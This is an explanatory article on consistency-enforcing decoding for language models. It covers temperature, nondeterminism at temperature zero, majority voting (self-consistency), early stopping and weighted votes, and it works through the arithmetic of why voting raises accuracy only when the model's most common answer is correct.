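# Consistency-enforcing decoding: why giving the same answer to the same question can reduce hallucination, and where it fails

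## Why a model gives different answers to the same question

Consistency-enforcing decoding is a group of methods for getting more dependable answers from a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Decoding is the step that turns a model's internal probabilities into text. This step usually involves chance, so a model may answer a question correctly one time and wrongly the next. Some of the methods ask the model the same question many times and return the most common answer. Others store the model's earlier answers and check new ones for agreement with them. The main purpose of all these methods is to reduce hallucinations, which here means false statements that a model presents as fact.

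Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They argue for this strict definition because the answer "I am not sure, but maybe 1912" gives the reader a warning that "1912" alone does not.

A method can make a model consistent, meaning that it gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question, without making that answer true. Knowing why a model's answers vary helps explain how this can happen.

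### From token probabilities to an answer distribution

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. Sampling means drawing the next token at random with these probabilities. The software adds the chosen token to the text and the model computes new probabilities for the next one, so an early draw can change everything after it.

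If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1, their probabilities become 69% and 31% at temperature 0.5, and 55% and 45% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the more likely token approaches 100%. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software instead picks the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

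People who ask a question care about the answer more than the exact tokens, and many strings of tokens express the same answer. The probability that a model gives answer *a* to question *q* is the sum over all of them:

P(a | q) = Σ P(y | q), over every text y that gives the answer a

where P(y | q) is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in y, each computed after the ones before it. The full set of these probabilities, one for each possible answer, is the answer distribution. Its peak is the modal answer. Nobody can add up the sum for a real model, because there are far too many texts, so researchers draw samples (a sample being one answer drawn at random for a given prompt) and count.

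Greedy decoding does not always find the modal answer. Suppose a model can open its reply with one of three words, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. The 40% opening always leads to "Lyon", and both 30% openings always lead to "Paris". Greedy decoding returns Lyon every time, even though Paris is the modal answer at 60%. This matters most for models that write out long reasoning before answering, since many different lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer.

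### Two questions, two kinds of error

Two invented questions will serve as test cases from here on. Question A asks what year an obscure bridge opened. Question B has a popular wrong answer, just as many people name Sydney as the capital of Australia.

| | Right answer | Wrong answers | Chance that two samples differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 40% | six, at 10% each | 78% |
| Question B | 30% | one at 60%, another at 10% | 54% |

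The last column is calculated from the others. The probability that two samples both give a particular answer is the square of that answer's share, and the sum of these squares is the probability that the two samples agree. This is 0.4² + 6 × 0.1² = 0.22 for Question A and 0.3² + 0.6² + 0.1² = 0.46 for Question B. The model is more consistent on Question B but less often right.

Lowering the temperature makes the model more accurate on Question A and less accurate on Question B. If the answers are single tokens and the table describes temperature 1, then temperature 0.5 squares each share and rescales the results to add up to 1. The right answer to Question A rises from 40% to 73%. On Question B, the most common wrong answer rises from 60% to 78%, while the right one drops from 30% to 20%. At temperature 0, the model always gives the most likely answer, which is right for A but wrong for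 B.

In practice, temperature seems to have a small net effect. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared temperatures from 0 to 1 across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of them (60%). With prompts of about 32,000 tokens, the median gap between the best and worst temperatures was roughly 2 percentage points.

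The wrong answers to Question A are scattered errors, which change from sample to sample. A consistent error is a wrong answer that the model repeats in all or nearly all samples. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define this more strictly in *Too Consistent to Detect*. When the model's greedy answer is wrong, they draw 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They count the error as consistent only if all 15 mean the same thing as the greedy answer, so that each sample entails the greedy answer and is entailed by it.

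This test is strict. A wrong answer that the model gives with 95% probability would pass only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). The leading error on Question B, at 60%, would pass about once in 2,000 attempts, so it would almost never count as a consistent error, even though it is the model's most common answer. A later section covers how often real models make fully consistent errors.

### Variation at temperature zero

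In practice, greedy decoding (temperature 0) does not always give the same output, even though it removes the randomness of sampling. This contradicts Cohere's *Temperature*, a guide for developers from a company that makes language models, which says that a temperature of 0 "will always yield the same output".

The cause is rounding. Computers store each number with a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model performs a huge number of these additions for every token.

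The order of addition can differ between two identical requests because servers process many users' requests together, in batches, and the software picks a different order for different batch sizes. Batch size depends on traffic, so the numbers behind one person's answer depend on how many other people are using the server. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives this explanation and rejects the common guess that the cause is parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. It reports that the computations in a typical model give identical results when a server repeats them on identical input.

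The company measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference was only in wording. With software that keeps the order of addition fixed for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were the same, though such software repeats false answers as reliably as true ones. It is also slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

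Rounding errors are tiny, so they change a token only when two candidates are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two replies diverged from there. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model on the same texts one at a time and in batches of 32. Repeating the one-at-a-time run changed nothing, but batching changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), always where the two leading logits were within 0.05 of each other.

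If flips occurred independently at a rate of 0.19% per token, about a third of 200-token replies would contain at least one. The risk is higher for models that reason at length, because their replies are longer. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with greedy decoding on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. Its accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, which is fewer than three of the set's 30 problems. The variation disappeared when they used 32-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 16-bit format.

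Developers can no longer choose the temperature for many of the strongest models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature and two related sampling settings. According to an error message reproduced in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, GPT-5 accepts only the default temperature of 1. Anyone who wants more consistent answers from such a model has to work on the answers after the model generates them.

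### Rewording, earlier conversation and three kinds of consistency

The prompt is another source of variation. A model computes its probabilities from all the text before the answer, so rewording a question or asking it after an earlier conversation changes the distribution of answers. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compared these effects in two small models. At temperature 0, exact repeats of a prompt gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and 9% for Meta's llama3.1-8b. With small changes to the prompt, the rates rose to 57% and 27%. When the prompt reused previous answers, the rates were 20% and 10%. At temperature 0.7, nearly every run produced a new text, whatever the prompt.

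Those percentages count differences in wording, so "Queens, New York" and "New York City" would count as two outputs. A model's answers vary less than its wording. When Kim and colleagues varied the decoding settings, one family of models produced identical text only 34% of the time, but the researchers' classification of its answers agreed 85% of the time.

Researchers who call a model "consistent" may mean any of three properties. A model that says in each of twenty samples that the Rhine is longer than the Danube is consistent across repeated samples. If it names the Danube when asked "Of the Danube and the Rhine, which is the longer?", it is not consistent across rewordings. It also lacks consistency across logically related questions if, when asked for each river's length, it gives 1,230 kilometres for the Rhine and 2,850 for the Danube, because those figures contradict its original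 answer.

If a question has a single right answer, any of these inconsistencies proves that the model has said something false. But consistent answers can also be false. A model would pass all three checks if it answered "the Rhine" under every wording and invented river lengths to match.

### Inconsistency in current models

The problem has persisted as models have improved. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original that at least three of four human raters had solved and three variants with changed names, clause order or visual details. The right answer may differ between variants, but the task and its difficulty should stay the same.

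The researchers drew six samples per question at each provider's default settings. From these they computed single-try accuracy and a much stricter score, the chance that all sixteen draws are correct when four are taken for each of a family's four questions. If *c* of a question's six answers are right, the chance that four draws without replacement are all right is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,4) is the number of ways to pick four items from n. One wrong answer in six lowers this chance from 1 to 1/3. The family's score is the product of these chances over its four questions.

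The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try but averaged 86% on the sixteen-draw score, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The gap is wider lower down the table. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on one try and 63.0% on sixteen, though refusals to answer account for about 4 points of its shortfall.

Some drop is inevitable, since even a model with an independent 1% chance of error on each draw would get all sixteen right only 85% of the time. The top five models err on about 3% of draws, so if those errors fell at random, the average would be near 60%. It is 86% because the errors are concentrated on a few questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model failed on all six samples, and the other half from questions it got right on one to five.

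Models differ greatly in how much their errors vary between samples. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, answered 83.6% of questions correctly at least once in four samples, but only 52.6% correctly all four times. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the figures are 97.9% and 97.5%. Its few errors hardly vary between samples, so asking it again would correct almost none of them.

These numbers overstate how often models fail at everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had gotten wrong. That selection can't fully explain the failures, though, since 16 of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished. The models also share failures. In one family of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant had 78 wrong samples out of 108, while the other three questions in the family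 had 11 wrong samples in total.

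## Taking the most common of several answers

The simplest way to get steadier answers from a model is to ask it the same question several times and keep the most common answer. Researchers often call this kind of majority vote "self-consistency". It uses only the finished answers, so it doesn't require control over the temperature or access to the model's internal probabilities.

### How a vote works

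1. Write a prompt that contains the question and asks for the final answer in a fixed form, such as a last line beginning "The answer is".
2. Draw N samples at a temperature above 0, each in a new conversation. (At temperature 0 they would nearly all be the same.)
3. Extract the final answer from each sample and set the rest of the text aside, including any reasoning.
4. Normalise the answers, so that different ways of writing one answer count as the same.
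5. Count the votes for each answer.
6. If two answers tie for first place, apply a rule chosen in advance, such as drawing one more sample or taking whichever of the two appeared first.
7. Return the winner.

As a formula, the result is

â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), with i running from 1 to N

where aᵢ is the normalised answer from sample i, and 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if that answer is *a* and 0 if it isn't. The sum is the number of votes for *a*, and argmax picks the answer with the largest sum.

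Suppose the bridge in Question A opened in 1931, and seven samples end with "1931", "1929", "In 1931.", "1934", "It opened in 1931", "1929" and "1913". After normalisation, 1931 wins with three votes, while 1929 has two, and 1934 and 1913 have one each. The agreement (the share of samples that give the winning answer) is 3/7, or 43%, so a "majority vote" does not need a majority. Without step 4, the three ways of writing 1931 would count as separate answers with one vote each, and 1929 would win.

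Normalising is easy for numbers, dates and multiple-choice letters, and much harder for whole sentences, which need other ways of counting.

The share of samples that give an answer, whatever reasoning led to it, estimates that answer's total probability. With enough samples, the answer that wins the vote is the model's most probable one.

### The original results

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes worked examples so that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They reasoned that a hard problem can usually be solved correctly in several ways, all giving the same answer, while faulty attempts are less likely to agree on the same wrong answer.

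In one of their examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. How far apart are the stops? With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM model subtracted 20 from 60, ignoring the second stop, and answered 40. In one random sample, it computed 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. In another, it placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25.

The researchers tested four models: UL2 (20 billion parameters), LaMDA (137 billion), GPT-3 (175 billion) and PaLM (540 billion). They drew 40 samples per question, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model, and averaged the results over ten runs. The baseline was greedy decoding with the same prompts. For PaLM, accuracy changed as follows.

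| Benchmark | Type of question | Greedy decoding | Vote over 40 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade-school maths | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| AQuA | algebra, multiple choice | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| SVAMP | short arithmetic problems | 79.0% | 86.6% |
| StrategyQA | yes/no, several steps | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| ARC-challenge | school science | 85.2% | 88.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday knowledge | 79.0% | 80.7% |

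UL2, the weakest model, gained less, going from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. In most cases accuracy levelled off quickly as the number of samples grew, and Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 samples.

Two of their side experiments help to locate the source of the gain. A single random sample is less accurate than greedy decoding, so a vote has to make up that loss before it helps. On AQuA, UL2 was right 19.7% of the time with one sample and 23.6% with greedy decoding, and the vote only did better with five samples (24.9%). They also tried varying the prompt by putting the worked examples in 40 different orders, decoding greedily each time and taking a vote. This raised LaMDA's score on GSM8K from 17.1% to 19.2%, while a vote over 40 random samples raised it to 27.7%, so most of the gain came from variety in the reasoning itself.

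These results come from reasoning tasks and models from 2022 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how much a strong model gains today. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, sampled Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 15 times per problem on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 98% to 99.6%, using about 15 times as many tokens, but the model had few errors to correct in the first place. Loo also had a second model choose among the samples instead of counting votes as Wang and colleagues did. Because of this change and the use of nearly solved benchmarks, the study does not show how voting affects a current model's accuracy on problems it finds hard.

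### Why repeated askings agree

Taking the most common answer makes a model more consistent even when it doesn't make the model more accurate. In a large set of samples, each answer's share stays close to the model's underlying probability of giving it, so a second set will probably have the same most common answer.

On Question A, two single samples agree 22% of the time, while two separate votes, each over 40 samples, agree about 98% of the time. On Question B, where the most common answer is wrong, voting raises agreement from 46% to about 96%. A user would see very consistent answers to both questions, but the answer to Question B would usually be wrong.

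If the two most likely answers have nearly equal probabilities, the winner can change from one vote to the next, even with many samples. Voting also improves consistency only across repeats of the same prompt, since a reworded question may have a different most likely answer.

### Voting and greedy decoding on factual questions

Greedy decoding also gives the same answer almost every time, and it generates only one answer instead of 40. Voting is therefore worth using only if it finds better answers than greedy decoding does.

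For a short factual question that the model answers without reasoning, there is little reason to expect voting to improve on greedy decoding. If the answer is a single token, the most probable token is by definition the most common answer, so a vote can only arrive at the answer greedy decoding already gives. Names and dates often take several tokens, so the two methods can differ, as in the earlier example where greedy decoding gave Lyon although Paris was more probable overall. But they have less room to differ than on a maths problem, because there are far fewer ways to state a year than to reason through a solution.

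*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy decoding with taking the most common of many sampled answers, using about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, book authors, record labels and manufacturers. Three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered each question once with greedy decoding and 1,000 times at temperature 1. On average, a random sample was right 13.3% of the time, greedy decoding 21.2%, and a vote over all 1,000 samples 22.0%. The vote was more accurate than greedy decoding by 1.6 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 0.9 for Mistral-7B, but less accurate by 0.1 for Gemma-2-9B.

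The vote gained 8.7 points over a random sample but only 0.8 over greedy decoding, so its apparent benefit depends heavily on the baseline. The same issue may affect other results. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) tested voting over 10 samples, drawn at temperature 0.9, on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. Compared with a single "vanilla" path, voting raised accuracy from 62.4% to 72.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 48.1% to 56.1% for Qwen3-8B, but only from 85.2% to 86.3% for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. If the vanilla path was a random sample at the same high temperature, greedy decoding might have achieved a good part of the improvement without the extra samples.

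Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) compared voting with greedy decoding in *Beyond Reasoning*, and their results agree with those of Gekhman and colleagues. They told three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer with a single name or term and no reasoning. On TriviaQA, PopQA and Natural Questions (a set of real search queries), a vote over 32 samples gave only marginal gains, and using 8, 16 or 64 samples instead made no meaningful difference. They explain that a vote approximates the mode of the distribution, so it can't recover a right answer that the model gives only rarely. Further training could recover such answers. When they rewarded the models for correct answers, Llama-3.1-8B's score on Natural Questions with greedy decoding rose from 30.2% to 46.4%, because training had moved many right answers from the tail of the distribution to its peak.

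Voting over many samples misses many right answers that appear among them. In the study by Gekhman and colleagues, the right answer appeared at least once in 1,000 samples for 44.3% of questions, twice as many as the vote got right. Some of those right answers must be lucky guesses, though, and voting won't select an answer that appears only three times in a thousand samples.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) make a more general argument in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They argue that extra computation can't help much with facts that nobody could infer from the question, such as a particular person's birthday, because a fixed model cannot gain information about the answer that it doesn't already contain. Their main experiments tested longer reasoning, not voting. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, used more than eight times as many reasoning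 tokens with almost no change in accuracy. The argument also applies to voting, but it only sets an upper limit on accuracy, and the 44.3% figure suggests that voting may fall well short of that limit.

Voting helps more when a factual question takes several steps and the model writes them out. Wang and colleagues found that it raised PaLM's accuracy from 74.2% to 78.4% on the yes/no questions of BoolQ, and from 28.9% to 33.8% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from more than one document. The reasoning can go wrong in different ways across samples, so a vote can remove some of the errors. Even this gain may not carry over to newer models. On 250 HotpotQA questions, Loo found that voting over 20 samples improved Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, or one question. Voting can also do harm when a model's most common answer is wrong. *When Self-Consistency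 Backfires* (2026) reports that it hurt two small models on most of the 198 graduate-level science questions in one benchmark.

### Stopping early

A vote over N samples uses roughly N times as many output tokens as a single answer, which raises the bill. The samples can run in parallel, so the wait need not grow much. Many of the extra samples are wasted on easy questions, where the first few already agree.

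Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, introduced a method that draws samples one at a time and stops once the leader looks safe. After each sample, it compares the leading answer, with v₁ votes, to the runner-up, with v₂. Let x be the leader's true share among samples that give one of these two answers, and treat every value of x from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. The probability that the leader really is the more common answer is then

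P(x > 0.5) = ∫ x^v₁ (1 − x)^v₂ dx from 0.5 to 1, divided by the same integral from 0 to 1

Sampling stops when this probability passes 95%, or when the count reaches a maximum such as 40.

If there is no runner-up, the formula reduces to 1 − 0.5^(v₁ + 1). Three identical answers give 93.8%, just below the threshold, and four give 96.9%, which passes. The leader needs six votes to pass if a rival answer has one vote, and eight if the rival has two.

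The researchers tested the rule on 17 sets of reasoning and programming problems. It reduced the number of samples by a factor of 3.3 on average, and by up to 7.9, while accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. The size of the reduction depends on how much the model's answers vary. With a maximum of 40 samples, the rule used an average of 10 for GPT-3.5 and about 22 for the weaker Vicuna-13B.

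The 95% in this rule is confidence about which answer the model gives most often, not about whether that answer is true. On Question B, the first four samples all give the popular wrong answer 13% of the time, and sampling then stops. All four are correct less than 1% of the time.

Checking after every sample also creates more chances for a false lead. If a model gives two answers with equal probability, its first four samples agree one time in eight, and the rule then stops even though neither answer is more common. *CITE* (2026) presents a stricter stopping rule that limits the chance of wrongly certifying an answer as the most common, however often the program checks.

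A simpler rule, from *Escape Sky-high Cost* (2024), is to draw samples in small groups and stop as soon as all the samples in one group agree. BlendASC, a more elaborate method from *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026), divides one budget of samples among many questions according to how uncertain each question's answer still is.

### Weighting votes by confidence

A plain vote counts a hesitant answer as much as a confident one. A weighted vote gives each sample a confidence score cᵢ and adds up the scores:

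â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ cᵢ · 1(aᵢ = a)

In the bridge example, suppose the three samples for 1931 have scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and the two for 1929 have scores of 0.8 each. Then 1929 wins by 1.6 to 1.4, so weighting the votes replaces the right answer with a wrong one. If the samples for 1931 had the higher scores instead, weighting would increase the right answer's lead.

Weighting the votes well can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a model that is right 60% of the time. An unweighted vote needs 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy, but fewer than 10 are enough if right answers carry twice the weight of wrong ones.

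Such weights are hard to find. Wang and colleagues weighted each sample by the probability the model had assigned to its text, adjusted for length. PaLM scored 74.1% on GSM8K with these weights and 74.4% without them, because the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions.

Factual questions seem especially difficult in this respect. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier on a model's internal activations, to predict whether an answer was correct. They measured it by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe did well at telling questions the model could answer from ones it couldn't. But among answers to the same question, its AUROC was only about 0.65, no better than counting how often each answer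 appeared. Choosing the answer with the highest score gave nearly the same accuracy as a majority vote. A weighted vote depends entirely on how well the scores rank answers to the same question, because confidence that rises or falls equally for all of them can't change the winner.

Scoring also adds computation, often because a second model reads and rates every sample's reasoning. *VecCISC* (Petullo, George and colleagues, 2026) filters out samples whose reasoning duplicates another's or has broken down before scoring the rest, and reports using 47% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines weighting with early stopping. It accepts the first sample if the model's confidence is high enough, and otherwise keeps sampling until the weighted evidence is strong enough.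 With a small Gemma model on GSM8K, this reduced computation by up to 70% at the same accuracy.

### Examining the minority answers

A vote discards every losing answer, even though a disagreement can point to the step where the reasoning went wrong. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2024) try to use that information in *Mirror-Consistency*. Their program compares each new answer with the most common answer so far. If the two differ, the program shows the model both and asks it to work out why they disagree and suggest something to check. The program adds the suggestion to a checklist that is included in the prompt for the next sample. A majority vote over all the answers determines the final answer.

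Generating ten answers this way takes 19 calls to the model, so the fair comparison is with a plain vote over 20 samples. Across four models and four sets of reasoning problems, Mirror-Consistency did better than the plain vote in 11 of the 16 cases, worse in three and equally well in two, with an average gain of about 0.75 percentage points. The largest gain was for Qwen-turbo on the arithmetic set SVAMP, from 79.1% to 83.0%. Gains were generally bigger in arithmetic than on commonsense questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model can correct a calculation error by checking again, but that gaps in its knowledge remain. If so, the method is less promising for correcting misremembered dates than wrong sums.

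It also has to run the samples one after another, which makes the user wait longer than a plain vote would. The samples are no longer independent, because an early mistake in the checklist can affect every later answer. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

### Reusing text that samples share

Samples for one question often begin with the same words. When asked for the capital of Brazil, a model may start most of its replies with "The capital of Brazil is", and a standard program recomputes the probabilities for that phrase in every sample. *Decoding Memories* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the Decoding Memory Pipeline, which stores the tokens and logits of each finished sample. As long as a new sample matches the beginning of a stored one, the program looks up the logits for the next token instead of computing them with the model. It still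 draws the token at random, so the samples come from the same distribution as in standard sampling.

Two other shortcuts save more time but do change that distribution. If the stored token had a probability above 80%, the program reuses it without a random draw. The program also gradually lowers the temperature for words that seem to contribute little to the answer, so more samples share the same phrasing.

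The researchers tested the full pipeline with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on four sets of questions. It ran 1.9 to 2.8 times as fast as ordinary sampling, which they round to "up to 3x". For Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, most of the saving came from the exact lookup, which leaves the distribution unchanged. The lookup alone skipped the computation for 56.9% of tokens, and adding the two shortcuts raised this to 66.8%.

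Gao and colleagues built the pipeline to detect hallucinations from disagreement among samples. Averaged over seven detection methods, AUROC fell by at most 0.005 in any combination of model and dataset. These figures measure detection accuracy, so they don't show whether the two shortcuts change which answer wins a vote. The stored data takes extra memory, and the speed-up should be smaller for models that reason at length, because two long chains of reasoning usually diverge early and share little text after that.

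## When a vote finds the truth: the arithmetic

Voting raises accuracy on a question when the answer the model gives most often is right, and lowers it when that answer is wrong. The arithmetic is simplest for a question with two possible answers, such as yes or no.

### Two possible answers

Suppose each sample is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. A vote over five samples is right if three, four or five of them are right, which has probability

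10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

There are 10 ways to choose which three samples are correct and 5 ways to choose which four are. The same calculation gives these accuracies for other cases.

| One sample | Vote over 3 | Vote over 5 | Vote over 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 15% |

Each column adds up to 100%, because the second row is the first with the two answers swapped.

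To see why 50% is the dividing line, start with an odd number of samples, 2m + 1, and draw two more. The new samples change the result only if the vote stood at m + 1 to m and both of them go to the side that was behind. Let p be the chance that a sample is right and q = 1 − p the chance that it is wrong. The chance of turning a wrong result into a right one, minus the chance of the reverse, is

C(2m + 1, m) × (pq)^(m + 1) × (p − q)

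where C(2m + 1, m) is the number of ways to pick m samples out of 2m + 1. Everything in this product is positive except possibly p − q. So two extra samples always help if p is above one half and always hurt if it is below. With p = 0.6, going from one sample to three adds 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, and going from three to five adds 3 × 0.24² × 0.2 = 0.035. Each further pair adds less than the one before.

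### Three samples on Questions A and B

Most factual questions have more than two possible answers. On Question A, the model gives the right year 40% of the time and each of six wrong years 10% of the time. On Question B, it gives the right answer 30% of the time, one wrong answer 60% of the time and another 10%.

With three samples and ties broken at random, the right answer wins if it gets two or three votes. If all three samples differ and one of them is right, it wins one time in three.

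For Question A:

- Two or three right samples: 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352
- One right sample and two different wrong ones: 3 × 0.4 × (0.6² − 6 × 0.1²) = 0.36, of which a third is 0.12
- Total: 0.472

For Question B:

- Two or three right samples: 0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.216
- Three different answers: 6 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.108, of which a third is 0.036
- Total: 0.252

In the first calculation, 0.6² is the chance that two samples are both wrong, and 6 × 0.1² is the chance that they give the same wrong year. The difference between the two questions grows with more samples.

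| | 1 sample | 3 samples | 5 samples | 40 samples | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 40% | 47.2% | 59.6% | about 99% | 100% |
| Question B | 30% | 25.2% | 22.0% | about 2% | 0% |

The model is usually wrong on Question A, but voting makes it almost always right because its wrong samples often name different years. If they all gave the same year, only the first line of the working would count, and a vote over three samples would be right 35.2% of the time, worse than the 40% for a single sample. The other 12 points of the three-sample vote's accuracy come entirely from cases in which two wrong samples name different years, so that neither year has more votes than the right one.

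### A lead is enough

The right answer can therefore win without a majority, as long as it is more common than any single wrong answer. This can happen even at low accuracy if the errors are scattered. For example, a model might answer a question correctly 40% of the time. If the other 60% is spread evenly over six wrong answers, voting over many samples moves accuracy toward 100%. If the other 60% all falls on one wrong answer, voting moves accuracy toward 0%.

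List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, proved the general rule for elections with any number of options. They assumed that voters choose independently with the same probabilities, and that each voter is more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one. The chance that the correct option gets the most votes then tends to 1 as the number of voters grows. If there are k options and errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, each voter only has to be right more often than 1 time in k.

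Their worked examples show that the correct option's lead over its closest rival matters more than how often each voter is right. When each of 101 voters has a 40% chance of choosing the correct option and 35% and 25% chances of choosing its two rivals, the correct option wins outright 69% of the time. When the chance of choosing the correct option is only 35%, but four rivals split the rest 20%, 15%, 15% and 15%, it wins outright 97% of the time.

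### How fast a vote settles

A bound from Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, puts a number on the speed. Let p₁ be the probability of the right answer and pₖ the probability of wrong answer k. If p₁ is the largest, a vote over N samples is right with probability at least

1 − Σₖ exp(−N(√p₁ − √pₖ)²)

One way to derive it is to compare the right answer with a single rival. Score each sample +1 for the right answer, −1 for the rival and 0 for anything else. The rival can tie or win only if the total is zero or less. For any t > 0, a standard inequality (Chernoff's) limits the chance of that to

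(1 − p₁ − pₖ + p₁e^(−t) + pₖe^t)^N

The bound is tightest when e^t = √(p₁/pₖ), where the bracket becomes 1 − (√p₁ − √pₖ)². Since (1 − x)^N is at most e^(−Nx), the bound for rival k is at most e^(−N(√p₁ − √pₖ)²), which is one term of the sum. Adding the terms for all rivals covers every way the right answer can fail to win.

For Question A, (√0.4 − √0.1)² is 0.1, so the vote is right with probability at least 1 − 6e^(−0.1N). At 40 samples, this lower bound is 89%, while the true probability is about 99%.

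When some wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the same reasoning shows that the vote is right with probability at most exp(−N(√pₖ − √p₁)²). On Question B, that probability is at most 13% with 40 samples and 0.6% with 100.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a cruder bound that shows the role of the lead more clearly. A vote over N samples returns the modal answer with probability at least 1 − (M − 1)exp(−Nγ²/2), where M is the number of possible answers and γ is the modal answer's lead over the runner-up. Because γ is squared, halving the lead quadruples the number of samples needed for the same guarantee. The guarantee applies whether or not the modal answer is true.

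### The modal ceiling

In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of voting on a set of questions tends to the share of questions whose modal answer is correct. They call this limit the modal ceiling. The proof assumes that no question has a tie for the modal answer, and it takes three steps.

1. On any one question, each answer's share of the samples approaches its probability, by the law of large numbers. The number of possible answers is finite, because a model's outputs have a maximum length. So all the shares eventually come within γ/2 of their probabilities, where γ is again the modal answer's lead, and from then on the modal answer has the most votes.
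2. The vote's accuracy on that question therefore tends to 1 if the modal answer is correct and to 0 if it isn't.
3. Averaging these ones and zeros over all the questions gives the share whose modal answer is correct.

Suppose half of a benchmark's questions behave like Question A and half like Question B. A single sample is right 35% of the time, a vote over three samples 36.2%, and a vote over five 40.8%. As the number of samples grows, accuracy approaches 50%.

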